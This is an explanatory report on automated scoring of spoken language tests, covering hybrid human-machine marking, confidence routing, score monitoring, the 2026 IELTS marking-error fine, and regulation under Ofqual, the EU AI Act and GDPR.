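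*Dialogue-based computer-assisted language learning systems for second language speaking development* (Hou and Min, 2025) combined 89 results from 16 studies of systems that hold conversations with learners. The average effect on speaking was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.89. Systems that corrected learners had no significant advantage over those that did not, so much of the benefit may come from the practice itself. However, Hou and Min recorded whether a system gave corrections but not how good the corrections were. Fifteen of the 16 studies had fewer than 60 learners. The search ended in May 2023, so the results provide little evidence about current LLMs.

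Other studies compare machine feedback with teacher feedback to test whether it can replace human feedback. In Ayaz Yılmaz and Er (2026), *AI-generated versus teacher feedback*, learners of English received feedback on their oral presentations from either AI or a teacher. The two groups improved by similar amounts, and anxiety about public speaking fell more in the AI group.

Similar gains do not prove that two kinds of feedback are equally effective, especially in small studies. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Automated versus peer assessment*, randomly assigned 52 learners to automated assessment or to a mixture of self, peer and teacher assessment. With 26 learners in each group, the 95% confidence interval for a difference would extend about 0.55 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so the study could easily miss a useful advantage for either method.

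Claire Labs' *How does AI compare to human feedback?* summarises a larger meta-analysis of 41 studies and 4,813 students, though it is not specifically about speaking. The meta-analysis found no statistically significant difference in learning between AI and human feedback (0.25, interval −0.11 to 0.60).

The evidence is weaker for clinical communication. *AI-enabled language technologies for language-mediated learning and clinical communication* (Qiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies and other sources relevant to international dental students. None measured whether learning lasted, carried over to real consultations, or benefited patients.

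None of these studies varied the accuracy of the scores, and accuracy is not among the 13 factors that Hou and Min tested. The average gains therefore can't show how accurate feedback needs to be.

Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning learners to receive the normal machine scores, the same scores with added random errors, or scores with a consistent bias, such as extra credit for speed. All groups would practice the same amount. Weeks later, human raters who did not know which group each learner was in would score the learners on new tasks. If the first two groups improved equally and the third learned to rush, that would support using moderately accurate scores for practice, as long as their errors were mostly random.

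### When learners know that feedback came from a machine

Learners might ignore machine feedback because they distrust it, or accept too much of it because it seems objective. In interviews, learners in Ayaz Yılmaz and Er's AI group described practical guidance, greater self-awareness and more confidence. But AI and teacher comments can differ in wording, detail and speed, so the study can't show how learners respond to knowing that a machine wrote the comments. To measure that, researchers would need to give two groups identical comments and tell only one group that a machine wrote them.

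Warning learners that the machine can be wrong is sensible but may not be enough. In the EduPanel study, experienced teachers received the same warning and clearly disagreed with only 44% of the planted errors. Learners usually know less about the skill, so they may catch even fewer.

### Checks before giving feedback to a class

A single class is too small for Haberman's test, so a teacher should ask the vendor for the required correlations, calculated from similar learners. The teacher can do the other checks with a few recordings.

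1. Score about 20 recordings on every criterion before looking at the machine's scores, and note each learner's weakest criterion. With four criteria, random guesses would match the teacher's choice about a quarter of the time.
2. Check 50 specific corrections against the recordings. If 40 are right, the true rate is probably between 67% and 89%. If many are wrong, turn off specific corrections and keep only the broader scores.
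3. Record the same answer twice, changing only one thing, such as the length of the pauses. The fluency score should change, while the grammar and content scores should stay about the same.
4. Follow the machine's advice and record the answer again. Ask a colleague which version is better without saying which is which. If the machine prefers the new version and the colleague repeatedly prefers the old one, the advice could teach bad habits.
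5. Hide any criterion that fails these checks, and tell learners which skills the feedback leaves out.

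## Combining machine and human marking, and monitoring it

Many tests use hybrid marking, in which machines score some performances or criteria and examiners score or check others. Each of the four common designs misses different errors.

| Design | Errors it catches | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| An examiner and the machine both score every answer, and another examiner settles large gaps | Isolated large mistakes by either, such as a mistyped score or a transcript ruined by noise | Errors that the examiner and the machine share, and errors too small to trigger a review |
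| The final score is a weighted average of the examiner's and the machine's | None completely, but random errors partly cancel out | Part of every systematic error |
| The machine scores everything, and examiners re-mark uncertain cases | Poor recordings and answers unlike those in the training data | Wrong scores in which the machine has high confidence |
| The machine scores alone, and examiners check a sample | Faults that affect many answers | Most mistakes that affect only a few candidates |

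If a second examiner steps in only when the machine and the first examiner differ by more than one point, a machine that scores speakers with one accent half a point too low will rarely trigger a review. Those speakers' results will be too low if the final score is an average of the machine's and the examiner's, but not if it is the examiner's alone.

Averaging works best against random error. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the examiners' errors had a variance of 0.26 and the machine's 0.10. If these errors are independent, an equal average has an error variance of (0.26 + 0.10) ÷ 4, or 0.09, barely better than the machine alone. Giving the machine 72% of the weight lowers this to 0.07, the minimum, but passes on more of the machine's bias. If the machine takes off 0.3 points for an accent, the candidate loses 0.15 points in the equal average and 0.22 in the weighted one. Averaging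 also needs a rule for large gaps between the two scores, because otherwise a recited speech that gets 1 from the examiner and 4 from the machine would receive 2.5 in an equal average.

Sampled checks protect the programme more than the individual candidate. Suppose a fault affects 50 of 10,000 answers and examiners check a random 2%. There is a 36% chance that the sample contains none of the 50, and each affected candidate has a 98% chance of receiving a wrong score that no examiner has checked.

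### A routing example with 1,000 answers

Routing means sending uncertain cases to examiners. It relies on a confidence value, an estimate of how likely the machine's score is to be right. In an invented example, a panel of experts has established the right score for each of 1,000 answers.

| Machine's confidence | Answers | Machine right | One examiner right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or above | 400 | 360 | 360 |
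| 0.7 to 0.9 | 350 | 250 | 280 |
| Below 0.7 | 250 | 90 | 175 |

Marking an answer costs £0.10 by machine and £2 by examiner. The programme can choose the threshold below which answers go to an examiner.

| Threshold | Share sent to examiners | Right scores | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No routing | 0% | 700 | £100 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 785 | £600 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 815 | £1,300 |
| Examiners only | 100% | 815 | £2,000 |

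Sending the first 250 answers to examiners adds 85 correct scores, at about £6 per additional correct score. Sending the next 350 adds only 30, at about £23 each. Sending the rest adds none, because the machine scores those answers correctly as often as an examiner does.

Agreement figures can make such a system look much better than it is. With the threshold at 0.9, examiners supply 600 of the final scores, so those 600 match automatically if a study compares the final scores with the same examiners' scores. On the other 400, the machine and an examiner would both give the right score about 324 times if their errors were independent. The study would report agreement of at least 92%, although only 81.5% of the final scores are right.

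Examiners should mark the answers routed to them without seeing the machine's score, because reviewers can miss even large machine errors. The experts in the EduPanel study missed large errors that had been planted.

Routing can also create unfair differences between groups. Suppose the machine marks everyone 0.3 points lower than examiners do, and 60% of one group's answers go to examiners but only 20% of another's. The first group loses 0.12 points on average and the second 0.24, even if both groups speak equally well. The machine's severity therefore needs correcting before routing begins.

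### When the machine is confidently wrong

In the example, 40 wrong scores have a confidence of 0.9 or above, so neither threshold catches them. Confidence usually reflects how clearly the software recognised the words and how closely the answer resembles its training data. A fluent memorised speech about the wrong topic can do well on both, because the recording is clear, the words are common and the speech resembles answers that examiners scored highly. If the machine does not measure relevance, being off topic does not lower its confidence.

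Raising the confidence threshold would mostly send more good answers to examiners. A separate check for the missing quality, such as relevance, would work better. Examiners also need to mark a random sample of high-confidence answers. If they mark only the uncertain ones, nobody will see the mistakes the software makes with high confidence, and retraining it on those marks will do little to correct them.

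The same sample shows whether the confidence values are accurate. Of the answers with a confidence of about 0.9, roughly 90% should have the right score. Researchers should check this for each large group of speakers, because the values can be accurate overall but too high for speakers with one accent.

### Linguaskill's 95.6% agreement

Linguaskill's speaking test provides a detailed public account of routing. Xu, Brenchley and colleagues (2020), in *Building a validity argument for the Speaking test*, describe a system that sent a test to an examiner if any of these conditions applied:

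- The grader had low confidence in its score, based on how closely the speech resembled its training data.
- The speech recogniser had low confidence in its transcript.
- The sound was poor.
- The machine's score was very low or very high, where it tended to be less reliable.

The last rule applies even when the machine's confidence is high, so it could catch a recited speech that gets a top score, but not one that gets a middling score.

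Cambridge's researchers compared machine and examiner grades on 9,286 tests, using six levels from below A1 to C1 or above. The machine alone gave the same grade as the examiners on 56.8% of tests and was within one level on 96.6%. The researchers wanted to catch nearly all the tests on which the machine was more than one level out, so they tried every combination of thresholds from a list of possible values and chose rules that caught 96% of these tests. With these rules, the hybrid matched the examiners' grades exactly on 95.6% of all tests.

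The 95.6% agreement rate is for the hybrid system, not the machine alone. Tests sent to examiners apparently count as matches, because the examiner's score replaced the machine's. Xu and colleagues say only that a "large proportion" of tests went to examiners, but agreement rose by 38.8 percentage points, so the proportion must have been at least 38.8%. If the machine was no more accurate on the tests it kept than on the rest, about 90% went to examiners. To have kept half of the tests, the machine would have had to match the examiners on 91% of that half.

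The figure also doesn't mean that the hybrid agrees with examiners better than they agree with one another. A single examiner's reliability (ICC) was about 0.90. A rough calculation from this and the spread of grades suggests that two examiners would give the same grade on only about 65% of tests.

### Who marks the major speaking tests

The large English tests now divide the work in very different ways. The table gives the most recent arrangements their owners have described.

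| Test | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL iBT, from January 2026 | Scores every speaking answer | Score answers on which the engine has low confidence, and review a random sample |
| PTE Academic, since 2025 | Scores every answer, and is the only scorer of pronunciation and fluency | Also score content in four speaking tasks |
| Duolingo English Test | Scores every answer | Review every test for cheating |
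| New Linguaskill, as of February 2025 | No role described | At least three examiners mark parts of each speaking test |

TOEFL has moved a long way towards machine marking. The blog TOEFL Resources reported in 2019 that one human and the SpeechRater engine now rated every speaking answer, instead of two humans. For the current test, Manna and colleagues describe routing and sampled checks but don't say how many answers people mark. Ren and Blackhurst note that the extent of human involvement is not public.

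That share matters because the engine is less accurate than TOEFL's raters. The engine's scores correlated at 0.89 with the average of two human ratings, while the two humans' ratings correlated at 0.96 with each other. By the agreement formulas given earlier, a third human's ratings would correlate at about 0.97 with that average. The 0.89 describes the engine's scores alone, unlike Linguaskill's 95.6%, so routing should make the final scores more accurate than this figure suggests.

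PTE Academic, Pearson's test for university and visa applicants, divides the marking by criterion. Pearson's *PTE changes 2025* explains that people score content in seven of the 22 task types, four of which are speaking tasks. If the human and machine scores differ, a second human decides. Human content scoring should catch a fluent answer to the wrong question, but it leaves no human check on pronunciation or fluency in individual answers. A machine can also penalise an accent, so Pearson is not justified in telling candidates that this arrangement stops their accent from affecting their score.

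A grading engine calculates the scores in the Duolingo English Test. Duolingo says that human proctors review every test to protect its integrity, but they don't give a second score, though they may notice someone whispering answers. In one speaking task, the software scores each answer immediately and uses the result to choose the next question. A scoring error can therefore change what the candidate is asked, and re-marking the recording afterwards cannot undo that.

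By contrast, examiners mark the speaking test in the new version of Linguaskill, according to Cambridge English's *Quality Assurance for Linguaskill Speaking & Writing* (February 2025). At least three examiners share each candidate's answers so that one examiner's severity has less effect.

### Filters and manipulated answers

Filters look for answers that the scoring model should not score alone.

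| Problem | What a filter can measure | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Seconds of speech or number of words | Flags a beginner who says very little |
| Noise | Background sound and distortion | Misses a second person speaking clearly |
| Another language | The recogniser's confidence in its transcript | Flags a strong accent or a speech impairment |
| Off-topic speech | Similarity in meaning to the question or to good answers | Misses an answer that mostly repeats the question |
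| Memorised speech | Long runs of words shared with known scripts or other candidates' answers | Misses a script that nobody has collected |

The language filter works because a recogniser built for English transcribes any speech as English words. Speech in another language matches those words poorly, so the recogniser's confidence score falls. Linguaskill's researchers tested such a filter on 284 tests, and it caught all 19 that were not in English. With only 19 cases, however, the true detection rate could be as low as 82%. The filter would also miss a memorised speech in clear English.

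IELTS's *What automarking means for language test validity and integrity* also mentions flags for irrelevant content, repetition and copying from the question. Pearson uses both AI and human experts to detect copied or unoriginal answers in PTE.

Human review is important because most flags can be wrong even when a filter is fairly accurate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are memorised, and the filter flags 90 of them along with 3% of the genuine answers. That makes 387 flagged answers, and giving them all a zero would wrongly penalise the 297 that are genuine.

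Tests with manipulated answers have shown that a scoring engine can reward tricks that would not fool an examiner. The essay engine described earlier, for example, rewarded repeated paragraphs. Filters can stop known tricks, but candidates and coaching schools can look for new ones.

A manipulation test should cover the whole marking system. Researchers can alter genuine recordings, for example by pairing them with the wrong questions, and count how many altered answers reach an examiner. If a filter flags 70 of 100 altered answers for examiners, and another five go to examiners because the machine's confidence is low, the remaining 25 would get a machine score that nobody checks. Researchers should look at those scores, repeat the test whenever a new trick appears, and keep the details of successful tricks confidential.

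### Identical repeat scores do not show accuracy

An examiner who marks the same recording twice may give it different scores, while many machines give it exactly the same score each time. This repeatability does not show that the scores are accurate, since a program that gives everyone a 2 is also perfectly repeatable, but vendors can present it as a sign of quality.

A study from Charité, Berlin's university hospital, shows how much repeatability and accuracy can differ. Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, had four LLMs score 122 written summaries of patient cases by medical students. Each model scored every summary five times on six criteria, with settings that minimise randomness. Two experts agreed on the reference scores.

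With only the rubric and the case, Claude Sonnet 4 gave essentially the same scores in all five runs (ICC = 1.00), but only 59% of them matched the experts' exactly. Its chance-corrected agreement with the experts was 0.985 on whether the student had identified the patient, but 0.334 on the use of precise medical descriptions such as "acute". Its wrong scores were as repeatable as its right ones, so averaging the five runs would not have helped.

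The ICCs for the less stable models need to be read with care because they apply to the average of five runs, while a student would normally get a score from a single run. Mistral 7B, the smallest model, had an ICC of 0.88 without marked examples, which corresponds to only about 0.59 for a single run.

Changing the prompt affected the models differently. When the researchers added three marked examples, average chance-corrected agreement with the experts rose from 0.63 to 0.70 for Claude but fell from 0.82 to 0.73 for Mistral Large. Adding explanations of the example scores and asking the models to reason step by step raised agreement to 0.77 for Claude and 0.85 for Mistral Large. A prompt that works with one model therefore needs testing again with another.

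All five runs used the same version of each model and took place within one or two hours, so the study can't show whether a score would stay the same after a supplier's update. These models are also old now, although newer ones would have the same problem.

### What to validate again after a change

When a supplier changes the scoring model, the test organisation can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and compare both with existing human scores. The comparison should cover each criterion, score level and large group of speakers. It should also count how many candidates would get a different result, because two versions can have the same average score and the same correlation with examiners but pass different candidates.

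Routing needs its own check, because a confidence of 0.9 from the new model may not mean the same as 0.9 from the old one. If the new model gives higher confidence values without being more accurate, the old threshold will send fewer wrong scores to examiners. A new speech recogniser can also disrupt the language filter and pause measurements, even if its transcripts contain fewer errors. Contracts should therefore require the supplier to name the exact version in use and give notice before changing it.

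New tasks require more work because old recordings can't show how people will answer them. Researchers need new recordings and human ratings, and must check again that the machine receives the evidence for each criterion. They also need new examples of off-topic and memorised answers for the filters.

The Linguaskill test behind the 95.6% figure included reading aloud and simple personal questions. Cambridge English's *Speaking For New Linguaskill and New Linguaskill Business* describes tasks that target levels B1 to C2 and include summarising information for a meeting, making a recommendation and responding critically to an argument. The old figure gives little indication of how well a machine would mark these tasks.

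Opening a test to younger candidates or a new country also requires new figures for agreement between machine and human scores, even if the tasks and the model stay the same.

### Seeded answers and control charts

Some changes come without notice, so a programme needs to monitor its scores continuously. *Monitoring the performance of human and automated scores for spoken responses* recommends charts and statistics for both SpeechRater and human raters, since either can change.

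Programmes can seed the machine's queue with pre-scored recordings, as they do for examiners. If a programme submits the same 200 recordings every week to a machine that normally repeats its scores exactly, any difference in the scores means something in the software has changed. The recordings should go through every stage that a candidate's answer does, including compression and speech recognition. The supplier should not have the reference scores, because it could train the model on them.

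Examiners also need to mark a random sample of new answers each week, including ones the machine scores with high confidence, because a fixed set of recordings can't reveal a new coaching script or a change in candidates' microphones.

A control chart helps separate real changes in these weekly results from chance. Suppose examiners mark 100 new answers a week, and during a stable period the machine scores them 0.05 points higher on average. If the gaps for individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, the weekly average has a standard error of 0.6 ÷ √100, or 0.06. The usual control limits are three standard errors on either side of the stable-period average, here −0.13 and 0.23. A weekly average of 0.26 would justify an investigation, because chance alone would produce a result outside the limits in about 0.3% of weeks.

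Small changes take longer to detect. If the machine becomes 0.1 points more lenient, the chart has a 9% chance of showing it in any one week, so detection would take about 11 weeks on average. With 400 answers a week, the weekly chance rises to 63%. Programmes can also investigate when eight weekly averages in a row fall on the same side of the normal value, which helps detect gradual drift.

Separate charts are useful for each criterion, for each large language group, and for the share of answers sent to examiners. If that share jumps from 25% to 35%, recordings may have become noisier, or an update may have changed the confidence values.

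When the gap between machine and human scores changes, the seeded recordings help show why. If the machine scores them differently than before, the software has changed. If the examiners do, their marking has drifted. If neither has changed, the cause is probably in the new answers, and someone should listen to the ones with the largest gaps. Until the cause is found, the programme can send more answers to examiners and hold back results near the pass mark.

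## Using machine scores for high-stakes decisions

A scoring error changes a decision about admission, progression or a visa only if it moves the candidate across the pass mark. TOEFL's speaking section has a standard error of measurement of 0.22 on its six-point scale. Suppose a university requires 4.5. If errors follow a bell curve and we ignore rounding, a candidate whose true score is 5.0 has about a 1% chance of falling short, while one whose true score is 4.6 has a 32% chance. The 0.22 is calculated from how consistent candidates' scores are across questions, so it leaves out any mistake that the scoring engine makes on every question.

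### How often two scores give different results

Suppose the machine's and the examiners' scores both follow bell curves, and each set passes the top half of the candidates. The share of candidates who pass on one set and fail on the other depends only on the correlation, r:

share classified differently = arccos(r) ÷ π

A diagram shows why. Each candidate is a point scattered at random around the centre, with no direction more likely than any other. Each set of scores divides the diagram with a straight line through the centre and passes everyone on one side. The angle between the two lines has cosine r, the correlation between the two sets of scores. Candidates who pass on one set of scores and fail on the other lie in the two opposite wedges between the lines. When r is 0.85, the angle is 31.8 degrees, so the wedges take up 63.6 of the 360 degrees and contain about 18% of candidates.

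| Scores compared | Correlation | Classified differently |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and human raters, average of 67 studies | 0.654 | 27% |
| Any two sets of scores | 0.85 | 18% |
| TOEFL's engine and the average of two raters | 0.89 | 15% |
| Any two sets of scores | 0.95 | 10% |
| Two TOEFL raters | 0.96 | 9% |
| A third TOEFL rater and the average of two (estimate) | 0.97 | 8% |

TOEFL's engine alone would classify nearly twice as many candidates differently as another human would, when each is compared with the same average of two human raters. ETS also has people score some answers, which should narrow the gap. Human raters elsewhere do worse. The reliability of 0.90 that IELTS reports for its speaking examiners implies that 14% of candidates would be classified differently, and two individual raters from the ICNALE archive would classify 38% of speakers differently on fluency.

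Using several tasks in a test reduces these figures because some errors cancel out. If 0.654 were the correlation for one answer and all errors were independent, the correlation would be 0.88 for the total of four answers and 0.94 for eight. The share classified differently would fall from 27% to 16% and then 11%. Adding tasks doesn't reduce errors that recur in every answer. If a tenth of the variation in the machine's scores came from accent, which the examiners ignored, the share could not fall below about 12%, however many tasks the test had.

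The pass rate also matters. When most students pass, overall agreement can be high even if the examiners would have passed many of the students the machine fails. In a clinical examination that 90% of students pass, a correlation of 0.85 means that only about 8% of students get different results from the machine and the examiners. But the machine fails 10% of students, and the examiners would have passed 38% of those. At a correlation of 0.70, the usual minimum for machine scores, the examiners would have passed 53% of the students the machine failed.

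### What a wrong pass or a wrong fail costs

If p is the probability that a candidate is competent, passing her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false pass, and failing her has an expected cost of p × the cost of a false fail. Passing is the better choice when:

p > cost of a false pass ÷ (cost of a false pass + cost of a false fail)

The cost ratios in the table are invented. The last column uses a standard error of 0.22 and assumes the candidate's true score is spread evenly around the score she got.

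| Decision | A false pass | A false fail | Ratio of costs | Probability needed to pass | Shift in pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting a medical student treat patients | Harm to patients | A resit and some delay | 9 to 1 | 90% | +0.28 |
| University admission | A student who can't follow seminars | A lost place, or a year's wait | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| A work visa | An employee who struggles with English | A lost job, or separation from family | 1 to 4 | 20% | −0.18 |

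People will disagree about the ratios, which also vary within each row. A false pass does far more harm when the visa is for a nurse than for a software developer. The test organisation is also harmed little by either kind of error, which is a reason for the university or government that uses the scores to choose the ratio.

When one kind of wrong decision does much more harm than the other, the test needs a more accurate machine as well as a different pass mark. With a standard error of 0.22, the higher medical pass mark would fail just under half of the students whose true scores are 0.3 above the original mark. If the standard error were 0.44, the mark would have to rise by 0.56, and nearly three-quarters of those students would fail.

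Immigration officers usually can't lower a language requirement for one applicant, but a testing programme can have examiners re-mark everyone just below the required score. Visa tests also have to ensure that the right person is speaking, which no agreement statistic measures. The British government wants a fully remote English test for visas, and in March 2026 IELTS withdrew its bid to run it because of security concerns, according to Times Higher Education's *IELTS pulls Home Office bid over remote testing security fears* (2026).

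### The IELTS marking errors

In June 2026 Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, fined the University of Cambridge £875,000 over automated marking errors in IELTS. The errors were in the listening and reading papers that candidates took on screen. They did not affect speaking, which trained examiners mark, along with writing. The automated system compared answers with a key that human experts had written and used no machine learning.

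Ofqual's *Notice of a Monetary Penalty in respect of Cambridge English* (2026) describes two faults. Software that passed data between two systems put the answer keys in the wrong order for four types of question in which candidates fill gaps in a sentence with words from a list. The marking system also should have ignored accents and umlauts, but it gave 0 to some correct answers that contained them.

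| Tests taken between August 2023 and September 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| All IELTS tests | 7,786,614 |
| Tests with a wrong mark | 93,865 |
| Tests with a wrong result for a paper or overall | 63,216 |
| Tests with a wrong CEFR level | 2,740 |

Cambridge corrected 21,717 overall scores, 20,602 of them upwards, and all but two changed by half a band. The overall score combines all four papers, so a candidate could miss a requirement even though the examiner had scored her speaking correctly. Of the people affected, 1,108 had taken the version of IELTS that the UK approves for visas.

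The faults went unnoticed for two years, until Cambridge repaired its error monitoring. Checking 300 random tests by hand against the correct key would probably have revealed them sooner. About 1.2% of tests had a wrong mark, so if the errors were spread evenly, a sample of that size would have had a 97% chance of including at least one. An independent audit traced the problem to a modernisation programme that began in 2019, and Cambridge accepted that it had introduced changes without adequate design checks or testing. Ofqual also took into account that Cambridge had given assurances about its answer keys in 2020, after earlier problems.

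A similar fault in machine-scored speaking would be much harder to detect, because examiners and machines often differ even when the machine is working properly. Suppose a fault lowered 1.2% of speaking scores by half a band. The average gap between machine and examiner would change by 0.006 bands. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 0.6 bands, a control chart with the usual limits would need about 90,000 double-marked answers for a 50% chance of detecting that change. Seeded recordings are far more efficient, provided they cover every type of task.

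Correction was slow even with a clear answer key. Cambridge told Ofqual about the errors on 8 September 2025. It first proposed raising all the results that were too low but lowering only some of the inflated ones. Ofqual replied that the default is to correct every result, and Cambridge agreed in October. Candidates received emails in November and December, more than two years after some of them had taken the test. Organisations commonly accept an IELTS result for only two years, so some corrections came too late to be useful.

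Everyone affected could choose a refund or a free resit, and Cambridge spent more than £6 million on redress and repairs. It identified four people whose wrong results had affected their visa eligibility. All four later resat the test and met the requirement. Ofqual found no evidence of serious harm from other organisations' use of the results, but warned that nobody can fully check how those organisations used them.

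Correcting a speaking engine's scores would also be less certain. Cambridge could identify which answers had received the wrong mark. A testing organisation that discovers a fault in a neural grader can use the repaired version to rescore any recordings it still has, but the new scores are estimates with errors of their own. Examiners would have to listen again to recordings with scores near a pass mark.

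### Whether a machine may decide alone

The best argument for machine-only decisions is that requiring a human marker can make more results wrong. The e-Assessment Association, a professional body for digital assessment, points out in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* that double marking and moderation exist because human judgement is inconsistent. Ma and colleagues' best grader had a correlation of 0.954 with examiners on complete Linguaskill tests, which implies different results for about 10% of candidates at a median pass mark. Two TOEFL raters would differ on 9%. These figures come from different tests, but they show that on some speaking tests machines no longer disagree with examiners much more than examiners disagree with one another.

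The association doesn't ask for machines to decide alone. Its main example is a project with more than 91% agreement with moderated marks, in which people handled the answers that the machine scored with low confidence. The result supports hybrid marking but provides little evidence of how well the machine would mark alone.

Those who want an accountable human to decide have three separate grounds, and they are not equally strong.

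The best-supported objection to machine scoring concerns construct coverage. As the example of recited speeches showed, a machine can agree closely with examiners in a trial and still not measure relevance, which an examiner can judge without special preparation. Defenders of machine scoring can reply that developers could add a measure of relevance and test it with altered recordings. That is a fair reply for known gaps, so whether the objection holds depends on evidence about the particular engine and test.

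The difficulty of explaining machine scores is a weaker argument against using them than it first appears. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Joanna Williamson (2026) says that even experts struggle to explain the outputs of large neural models, and that the methods for explaining them can mislead. But she classes older engines, which add up chosen features, as fully interpretable for experts, so the argument does not apply to every machine. Examiners' explanations have limits too, since the reason an examiner gives after scoring may not be what produced the score. The IELTS marking rules were fully explainable, but that did not help anyone notice that the keys were in the wrong order.

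Of the reasons to keep human raters, the need for appeals is the one that better machine accuracy weakens least. If a machine always gives the same recording the same score, running it again is pointless, and a candidate who thinks it misrecognized her speech needs a person to listen. Appeals don't require a human to mark every answer the first time, but they do require one to be available with the authority to change the result.

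Human involvement can also be nominal. The EduPanel study found that reviewers often miss machine errors, so an examiner who approves hundreds of machine scores a day may add little beyond formal approval. Joanna Williamson acknowledges that it is hard to add human review without losing the savings from automation. She concludes that current evidence does not support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, but that there are principled arguments for accepting it under the right conditions, with evidence from the particular qualification. Collecting that evidence is most likely to be worth the cost for tests that use similar tasks with similar candidates every year, such as the large English tests.

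The published figures for TOEFL don't yet meet the accuracy argument's own standard. The engine alone performs worse than a third rater, and ETS has not published how well the engine and examiners together perform near the scores commonly required for entry.

### The rules in late 2026

Ofqual told awarding organisations in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) explains that this is because its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and because bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency could make results unfair. The requirement for a human follows from Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking" (quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*). AI may support or check human marking. Ofqual published an updated policy on 16 July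 2026, and its notice says that the regulatory approach "remains the same" (reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*).

Computer marking against rules set by human experts does not count as AI under this policy, so the IELTS listening and reading system was allowed. It is less clear whether the policy allows PTE Academic, which Ofqual has regulated since 2010, according to its *Pearson notice of monetary penalty*. People score the content of some answers, but only software scores pronunciation and fluency. The 2024 policy prohibits using AI as the sole marker of students' work but does not specify whether software alone may score one criterion. An awarding organisation that plans to divide scoring this way should ask Ofqual before it starts building the system.

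The policy covers regulated qualifications in England. It doesn't cover a university's own examinations, such as most OSCEs, or tests in other countries. RM's *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment*, a blog post from a company that sells marking software, says some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements appear to allow.

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems used in education as high-risk, including those that decide admission or evaluate learning outcomes. Providers must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs, test accuracy and design for human oversight, so that people can understand the system's limits, monitor it and override it. The Act does not require an examiner to mark each answer, so it does not rule out machine-only marking, which Ofqual prohibits.

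These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. An engine already on the market by the December 2027 date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. The amendment also makes it easier to process sensitive personal data to detect bias, which could help organisations check scores for speakers with disabilities.

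Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions from their faces or voices in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A developer who wants to score a medical student's empathy by detecting whether she sounds sincere should take legal advice first. Checking a transcript for words that acknowledge the patient's fear is much less likely to fall under the prohibition.

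Data protection law already applies, regardless of when the AI Act's duties take effect. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws, but under the first two a person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a test company whose machine score determines whether a university rejects an applicant, even if a member of staff sends the rejection letter.

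The UK has loosened its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can make most significant decisions by automated means, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest it. These rules apply unless a human has a meaningful part in the decision, so merely approving the machine's output would probably not exempt it.

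Courts and regulators can consult professional standards, although these are not law. They also come closest to addressing the arithmetic at the start of this section. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), from three American research and professional associations, ask test organisations to report standard errors near each pass mark and to estimate how many candidates would get the same classification if they took the test again. They also ask for the reasoning and evidence behind any scoring algorithm, and advise against basing a major educational decision on a single test score. A vendor that supplies only an overall correlation with human raters has not met these standards.

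### Appeals

An appeal against a machine score should go to an examiner who has not seen the score and works from the original recording. The test organisation therefore needs to keep the recording, the transcript and the version of the software for as long as candidates can appeal. If the examiner finds that the recogniser transcribed a word wrongly, someone can check whether other candidates lost marks in the same way.

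The rule for combining the two scores needs as much thought as the re-marking. If the higher score always stands, every appeal gives the candidate a second chance to benefit from an error. If a candidate's true score is 0.2 below the pass mark, and the machine and the examiner each have a standard error of 0.22, she has an 18% chance of passing on one score. Her chance of passing on at least one of the two is 33% if the errors are independent. A university might accept that, but a medical school probably should not. It could instead replace the machine's score with the average of two new examiners' scores.

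Candidates also need money and confidence to appeal, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence that the scores are right. Appeals also don't reliably expose a fault that affects everyone. Before September 2025, some candidates with wrong IELTS results had formally queried them or paid to retake a paper, but the queries did not uncover the fault. Ofqual records that Cambridge later refunded these candidates' fees.
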